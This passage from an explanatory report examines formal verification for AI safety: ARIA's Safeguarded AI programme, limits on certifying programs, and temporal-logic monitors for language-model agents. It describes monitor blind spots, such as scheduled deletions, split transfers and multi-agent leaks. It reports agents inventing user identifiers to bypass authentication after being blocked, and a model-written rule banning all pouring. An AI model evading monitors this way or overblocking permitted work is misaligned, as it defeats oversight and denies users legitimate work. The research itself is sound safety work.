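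Dickson's other main argument is about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. Dickson replies that precisely predicting what a new virus does would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single simplified cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Collecting the starting data is just as hard, since a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

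A reader's comment on Dickson's post objects that the actual proposals are narrower, and Dalrymple and colleagues do mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If a machine refuses every sequence on a list, its labelling function only has to compare sequences with that list, and engineers could plausibly prove that it works. That proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. Dickson's objection applies to the broader version of the proposal, which is also in the paper.

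Dickson also says that supporters promise failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé correctly replied that the specification may allow some probability of harm, so the approach needs only a numerical limit on that probability. The definition of guaranteed safe AI includes such limits. His reply does not settle the argument, because any limit, whether 0% or 1%, holds only in the model.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered its critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Proving this does not require knowing the system's full starting state, which answers part of Dickson's objection about data.

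Ammann's argument is convincing for quantities with known physical limits but less convincing for people. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A set of reactions broad enough to include everything a reader might do would probably include a harmful reaction to almost any sentence, so the verifier would have to reject almost everything the chatbot wrote. Another comment described claims that useful over-approximations are feasible as "risible".

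Ammann replies to Dickson's point that guarantees will cover only short periods by arguing that short guarantees can be enough if there is a reliable backup. In one design, an advanced controller operates the system while the verifier checks, a couple of steps ahead, that a simpler and more cautious controller could still bring it back to safety. If the check fails, the simpler controller takes over. Repeating these short checks can keep the system safe indefinitely, for the same reason that the dock and the path formed an invariant. The design still needs a correct model of what the simpler controller can recover from.

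Ammann, Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a backup when observations stop matching the model. Like monitoring language models in deployment, this helps with errors that can be detected before they do damage, such as underestimating how slippery a road is, but not with a pier that collapses without warning.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues that with this approach "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend that effort directly on asking what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also objects to verifying the network itself, because even small language models have billions of parameters, far more than verification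 tools can usefully handle. A proof that treats a network's rounded numbers as exact real numbers may also not apply to the network that runs. This objection is weaker against checking outputs, because a short plan or control program is much easier to analyse than the network that wrote it.

In reply to the first objection, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then challenge them one by one, which is an advantage over a test report that leaves its assumptions unstated. But this works best for assumptions that are visibly doubtful. Reviewers would probably have approved the model with the missing collapse, because they too would have needed to think of the collapse to notice that it was missing.

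### How ARIA changed its programme

The most substantial attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's public research funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Ammann directs it now.

In its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Version 2.0, published in May 2026 as Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the programme changed course because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore moved £18 million set aside for training specialised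 AI models into its mathematical tools, and replaced the goal of consensus with that of making society more resilient.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains the first change. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop AI that could use the programme's tools, but Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed. General-purpose models were expected to acquire most of the abilities needed anyway.

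The applications changed too, and the programme now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Dalrymple said the focus widened to software and digital tools because information technology produces results sooner and because people will need better ways to oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks on their own.

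Verification is much easier in the new area, though ARIA does not list difficulty with world models among its reasons for the change. A firewall's specification might be that it never forwards a packet its rules forbid. A program can read the relevant labels directly from the packet, and the semantics of the programming language determine what the code can do next, so mainly the hardware is left to model. There is also good evidence that this works. Ammann cites an American military research programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's programme still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where it will again need models of physical processes.

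In the new thesis, specifications are claims in probabilistic temporal logic or comparisons with what would otherwise have happened, such as a limit on how likely harm is relative to doing nothing. The thesis also says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must examine these most carefully. AI may make the last of the four steps easy, but the first three remain. The document treats another of Dickson's objections as an open problem, namely that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them.

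ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists Martínez Suñé as the programme's science and technology lead, so both named replies to Dickson come from people who now help run it. That does not make their arguments wrong, but the verified systems the programme delivers by 2027 will be better evidence.

### When no procedure can certify every program

Two papers from 2026 describe a different limit on verification, which applies even when the environment is fully known. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that reads the code and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation. Each decision should come with a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

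To certify that a program is unsafe, it is enough to name the step at which it breaks the rule, because the gatekeeper can run it that far and look. But no system of certificates can cover every safe program. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and performs the forbidden operation if it finishes. That program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, the gatekeeper could confirm for every endless computation that it never finishes, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

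Some of these programs look ordinary. One program checks each even number from 4 upwards and breaks the rule if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct, for any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and breaks the rule only if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the search would find the certificate and the program would be unsafe. The rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the program never breaks the rule.

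This resembles the unlearnability theorem, since a violation of "never" can be detected in finite time but compliance can't be confirmed in finite time. But the cause is different, and Pérez-Acle calls this obstruction "computational, not informational".

| | Limit on learning | Limit on certifying programs |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | The transition probabilities | A procedure that works for every program |
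| What may be unlimited | Computing power | Knowledge of the program, the rule and its surroundings |
| Does it apply to a three-state environment? | Yes | No |
| Effect of a time limit | The number of samples needed becomes finite | Every case becomes decidable, but possibly no faster than by running the program |

The last two rows need some explanation. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it has run for that many steps without breaking the rule, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A small finite system can therefore be checked completely in principle, as the dock and the path were, but the learning limit applies even with three states. A time limit on the program gives the gatekeeper only limited help, because the program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. To be correct every time,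 the gatekeeper must take about as long as the program is allowed to run.

The limit on certification is less of a problem for guaranteed safe AI than it may seem, because a gatekeeper does not have to judge every program. It can refuse any program that lacks a certificate. As long as the certificates are sound, it then never admits an unsafe program, though it turns away some safe ones. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the troublesome cases were rare and came mainly from programs designed to cause trouble. An AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper might design such programs, but they would not help it if the gatekeeper refuses by default. Refusing uncertified programs does not help against a false world model, because a policy can have a valid certificate for an environment that differs from the real one.

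Gumbau Mezquita extends the undecidability argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next modification. Having a second general AI supervise the first does not help, because the supervisor is just as hard to certify.

A developer could respond by requiring a new proof for each version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions are necessary but says that each one limits how freely the system can change, how quickly a verifier can check it, or how exact the guarantee is. For a firewall, a delay before each update is a minor drawback. For a general agent, the new proof also requires re-examining the world model. If the modified system can do something its predecessor could not, the model has to include the consequences, and perhaps nobody has observed them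 yet.

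## What do temporal rules guarantee for today's language-model agents?

Nobody has a world model good enough to prove much about an assistant that reads email, runs code and spends money, yet developers already attach temporal rules to such assistants. In such an agent, a language model picks an action, such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result, and picks the next action. Developers usually train the model on text, human ratings and practice tasks, not on the temporal rule, which they put in separate software that checks or blocks the agent's actions.

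A program that blocks delete commands has nothing to learn, so it avoids much of the unlearnability theorem, which limits learners. The theorem matters when the program has to estimate from samples what an action will lead to, or when someone promises that the agent will eventually finish its task in an unknown environment.

### When the check happens

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for these agents. Temporal logic is the formal basis of 13 of them, more than any other formalism. The main designs differ in when they apply a rule:

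- Before deployment, a tool can check an agent's workflow if the workflow is a fixed graph of steps. AgentProof checked 18 workflows and found that 55% failed a policy requiring a human checkpoint. It takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but it cannot check plans that an agent makes up as it goes.
- While the model is writing an action, software can exclude any continuation that would break a rule. In retail and airline tasks, a system called Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%.
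- Just before an action runs, a monitor can compare it with the rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for this. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user.
- Several steps ahead, a monitor can estimate the chance of a future violation. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system earlier called Pro2Guard, do this with a probabilistic model learned from the agent's past runs.

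Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature approach, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They also give their lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

### One rule, step by step

In LTL, the rule "no file is deleted before a backup exists" is G ¬delete ∨ (¬delete U backup), which means that the agent either never deletes anything or deletes nothing until it has made a backup. The formula translates into an automaton with three states. The table shows how each action changes the automaton's state.

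| Current state | Agent makes a backup | Agent deletes | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup yet | Backup made | Violated | No backup yet |
| Backup made | Backup made | Backup made | Backup made |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space:

1. The agent proposes to list the files. The automaton stays in "no backup yet", and the monitor lets the command run.
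2. The agent proposes to delete a folder of old reports. This would take the automaton to "violated", so the monitor does not run the command. The automaton stays where it was, and the agent receives a message explaining which rule it would have broken.
3. The agent copies the folder to another drive. Once the copy succeeds, the automaton moves to "backup made".
4. The agent proposes the deletion again, and the monitor allows it.

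The monitor needs only the automaton's current state and the next action, so each check takes the same amount of computation after a million steps as after one. As long as every command passes through the monitor, no command labelled "delete" will run before one labelled "backup", however the model was trained and whatever the user typed.

Once the agent has backed up the reports, the automaton also lets it delete the family photographs, which may not be what the user wanted. To prevent this, the monitor needs a separate copy of the automaton for each file. It also needs correct labels, since a script can empty a file without using any command that looks like a deletion.

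### What a monitor can settle

A monitor can use only the actions so far, so what it can establish depends on the kind of rule. In the last row of the table, the arrow means "if the agent starts a server, then".

| Rule | Formula | Can the monitor detect a breach? | Can it confirm that the rule holds for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never send a password | G ¬send | Yes | No |
| No deletion before a backup | G ¬delete ∨ (¬delete U backup) | Yes | Yes, once there is a backup |
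| Eventually report to the user | F report | No | Yes, once the agent reports |
| Shut down every server you start | G (start → F stop) | No | No |

As with G ¬water, no clean record can prove that an agent will never send a password. This seriously limits a monitor that only watches. It matters less for a monitor that can block actions, because the protection comes from keeping the monitor running rather than from the clean record.

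The monitor also cannot refute "eventually report" while the agent is running. But if the agent announces that it has finished, that marks the end of the run, and the monitor can then check whether it has reported. AgentSpec allows rules that trigger at this moment. The designer can also set a deadline, which turns "eventually" into an "always" property.

ProbGuard uses deadlines for traffic rules. For example, when the light is green and the road is clear, the car must start moving within 10 seconds. The monitor starts a countdown at 100 and lowers it by one every tenth of a second. The countdown ends if the car moves, and the monitor records a violation if the countdown reaches zero first.

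### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the system

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism that works by monitoring a system as it runs can enforce only "always" properties, according to Basin (2012), who later refined the work.

Suppose a monitor enforces a rule perfectly, stopping every run that would break the rule and never interrupting a run that would comply. It must stop any run that breaks the rule after a finite number of steps. Because its decision depends only on the steps so far, it would also stop every other run that begins with the same steps. None of those runs can comply, since the monitor never interrupts a compliant run. So every violation shows up after finitely many steps, which is the definition of an "always" property.

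However, a monitor cannot enforce every "always" property. For example, it cannot enforce "always reply to the user within 10 seconds", because blocking actions does not make an agent reply and the monitor cannot stop time from passing. To enforce a rule, a monitor has to control the event that would break it, not just observe that event.

A monitor that can also insert actions or hold them back can enforce some rules outside the "always" class. For example, it can enforce "every email the agent sends is eventually logged" by holding each email until the agent writes the log entry. If the agent never writes the entry, the email is never sent, so the rule still holds.

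A monitor can enforce many unlearnable rules, such as G ¬water, but only if it can identify in advance which action would break the rule. For "never delete before a backup", the action itself is enough to identify a violation. In the earlier pair of environments, where one action leads to h and the other to the water at q, a monitor for "never enter q" would have to block one action without being able to tell which. A shield computed from a known list of possible transitions would solve this, but nobody has such a list for an agent with internet access. A rule about the agent's own actions is therefore much easier to guarantee than a rule about their consequences.

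### How well blocking works on known dangers

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that run code, carry out household tasks in a simulator, and drive simulated cars. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the dangers in each benchmark.

The code agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the requested fault, so there was nothing to flag. Without those categories, the rules caught 91%. The rules caught all 26 attempts to collect data from a risky website but only 3 of 25 programs with a side-channel vulnerability, a flaw that leaks secrets indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run.

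In the household simulator, the unprotected agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The cars obeyed the law in all eight scenarios that had previously led to violations.

These results are good, but only for dangers that somebody had already described. Even for similar tasks, seeing no failures in about 250 hazardous instructions rules out only failure rates above roughly 1.2% at 95% confidence. Checking a rule's condition takes only 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents run for 10 to 25 seconds per task.

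### Checking a sample of runs

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic to evaluate household agents rather than to block their actions. It first checks whether the model can translate a safety rule into a formula, then whether the model's plan satisfies the rules, and finally whether its actions satisfy them when run in a simulator. For the last stage, the researchers run each task five times, merge the runs into a tree that branches wherever they differ, and test the formulas on every branch.

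| Model | Formulas with the wrong meaning | Plans that succeed safely | Executed runs that succeed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.8% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.6% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

The last two columns are not strictly comparable because the plans and the executed runs come from different simulators and task sets. Still, the drop is large, and Zhan and colleagues attribute much of it to details missing from the plans, such as exactly where a robot puts down a phone.

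Checking sampled runs gives no formal safety guarantee. If an agent breaks a rule in one run out of ten, five sampled runs will all be clean 59% of the time. The formulas make the verdict on each run exact, but add no information about unsampled runs. Exact verdicts are still useful. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged runs without formulas, it missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. Feedback from the formal checks also improved the agent's safety rate by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for feedback from the model acting as judge.

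### Forecasting violations from past runs

ProbGuard is designed to warn before a violation is imminent. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another in recorded runs. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the monitor calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from then on and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold.

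In household tasks, an agent without a monitor behaved unsafely 40.6% of the time and completed 59.4% of tasks. With a threshold of 0.9, a monitor that stopped the agent reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but also reduced task completion to 10.4%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead resulted in 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% completion. Calculating the probabilities in advance shortened each check from 430 milliseconds to between 5 and 28 milliseconds for models with up to 16 states.

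In simulated driving, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, and its longest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation. But in the worst of the seven scenarios, the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. At a threshold of 0.5, the false alarm rate on safe runs rose to 75%.

ProbGuard's PAC guarantee for the accuracy of its estimates assumes, among other things, that the yes-or-no facts capture everything relevant to what happens next. If the robot is more likely to cause a fire when the pan contains oil, and no fact records the oil, the model treats pans with and without oil alike. Wang and Wei acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

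Another assumption concerns transitions that never appeared in the recorded runs. Plain counting gives them a probability of zero. To avoid this, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible. If a state has three possible successors and 100 recorded visits, a successor that never occurred then gets a probability of 1/103. The designer must know which transitions are possible, because any transition missing from the list still gets zero. Wang and Wei use plain counting for driving, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time and adding one to the counts would require an impractical number of runs.

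With plain counting, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 runs. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so they show how useful the monitor is in practice but do not certify it. If a rare transition causes an accident in 1% of runs, it will be absent from 30 recorded runs 74% of the time and from 185 runs 16% of the time. When it is absent, the model assigns that accident zero probability.

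This does not break the guarantee, because an estimate of 0 is within 0.1 of 1%, and that margin is too wide to rule out such rare transitions. But a 1% risk per run adds up over many runs, as it did for the certified robot. For endless runs, plain counting has no such guarantee. If a state has two equally unlikely exits, one safe and one unsafe, and only the safe one appears in the data, counting gives an estimate of 0 for the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state, instead of 50%.

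ProbGuard also learns from runs recorded before deployment and does not update its model afterwards. Once its warnings enter the agent's prompt, the agent may behave differently than it did in the recorded runs.

### What agents do after a block

Blocking an action does not make the agent finish its task safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out transactions for users under written policies. A monitor intercepted up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents looked for others, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. Each new attempt also gives the agent another chance to commit a violation that the monitor misses.

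The study tested two fairly small open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its figures. Agent-C had a better result, with GPT-5 completing 70.6% of tasks with it and 66.1% without it. Agent-C may have done better because it finds a permitted alternative to a forbidden action instead of only refusing it, but GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than the two in the study.

### From a sentence to a formula

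Most people state rules in ordinary language, so a person or a program has to translate them into LTL. A language model might translate the backup rule as G (delete → F backup), which means that every deletion is eventually followed by a backup. This is valid LTL and mentions the right events, but it allows the agent to make the backup after the file is gone. A monitor that can only stop the agent also could not enforce the formula, because it is not an "always" property.

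The first column of figures in the SENTINEL table shows how common such errors are. Nearly all of the stronger models' formulas were grammatical, but between 15.6% and 32.1% meant something different from the correct formula. Smaller models did much worse, and the figure for Qwen3-14B was 70.7%. At DeepSeek's rate, a set of ten rules would have only a 19% chance of being entirely correct if errors are independent. Newer models may do better, but the errors are hard to notice because a wrong formula still gives clear verdicts.

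The gap between grammatical and correct output is even wider for formal descriptions of whole planning problems. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, GPT-4o wrote grammatical descriptions 96.1% of the time but correct ones only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model wrote correct ones 34.2% of the time.

Zhan and colleagues found the errors by comparing each formula with a correct one, and a program can decide exactly whether two LTL formulas mean the same thing. In deployment there is no correct formula to compare with. A developer could have several models translate the same rule and look into any disagreement, though this would miss a misunderstanding shared by all the models. Testing a formula on short made-up runs also helps. For example, the run "delete, then back up" would immediately expose the wrong backup rule.

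Language models make similar mistakes when they write rules in AgentSpec's language. OpenAI's o1, since superseded, wrote rules for the household agent that missed about 29% of the unsafe cases. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids unsafely, it banned all pouring, which also stopped the agent from watering plants. Its rules for the code agent sometimes protected only the files mentioned in its examples.

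### Harms that no single action reveals

Even a correct formula with correct labels covers only what the monitor can read in the log. Suppose the agent writes a script that deletes a folder, then sets the operating system to run it next month. The log shows that the agent created a file and scheduled a task, but the deletion happens later, outside the agent's sequence of actions.

Harm can also build up from permitted steps. If a rule requires approval for transfers above $1,000, an agent can send $100 twenty times without approval. A formula that tracks the total would catch this, but only if someone thinks to write it. With several agents, one may read a confidential file and pass a summary to another, which emails it to a customer. Each agent may still comply with its own rules. Dantas and colleagues list such interactions among the problems that checking agents one at a time cannot solve.

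Even a complete log of an agent's actions cannot reveal some harms. For example, an assistant might read a patient's medical record and book appointments through a public calendar. If it books mornings for patients with one diagnosis and afternoons for everyone else, anyone who knows the pattern can infer the diagnosis from the calendar, though every booking is ordinary. Whether a booking leaks the diagnosis depends on what the assistant would have done with a different record. An LTL formula cannot express this dependence because it describes one run at a time.
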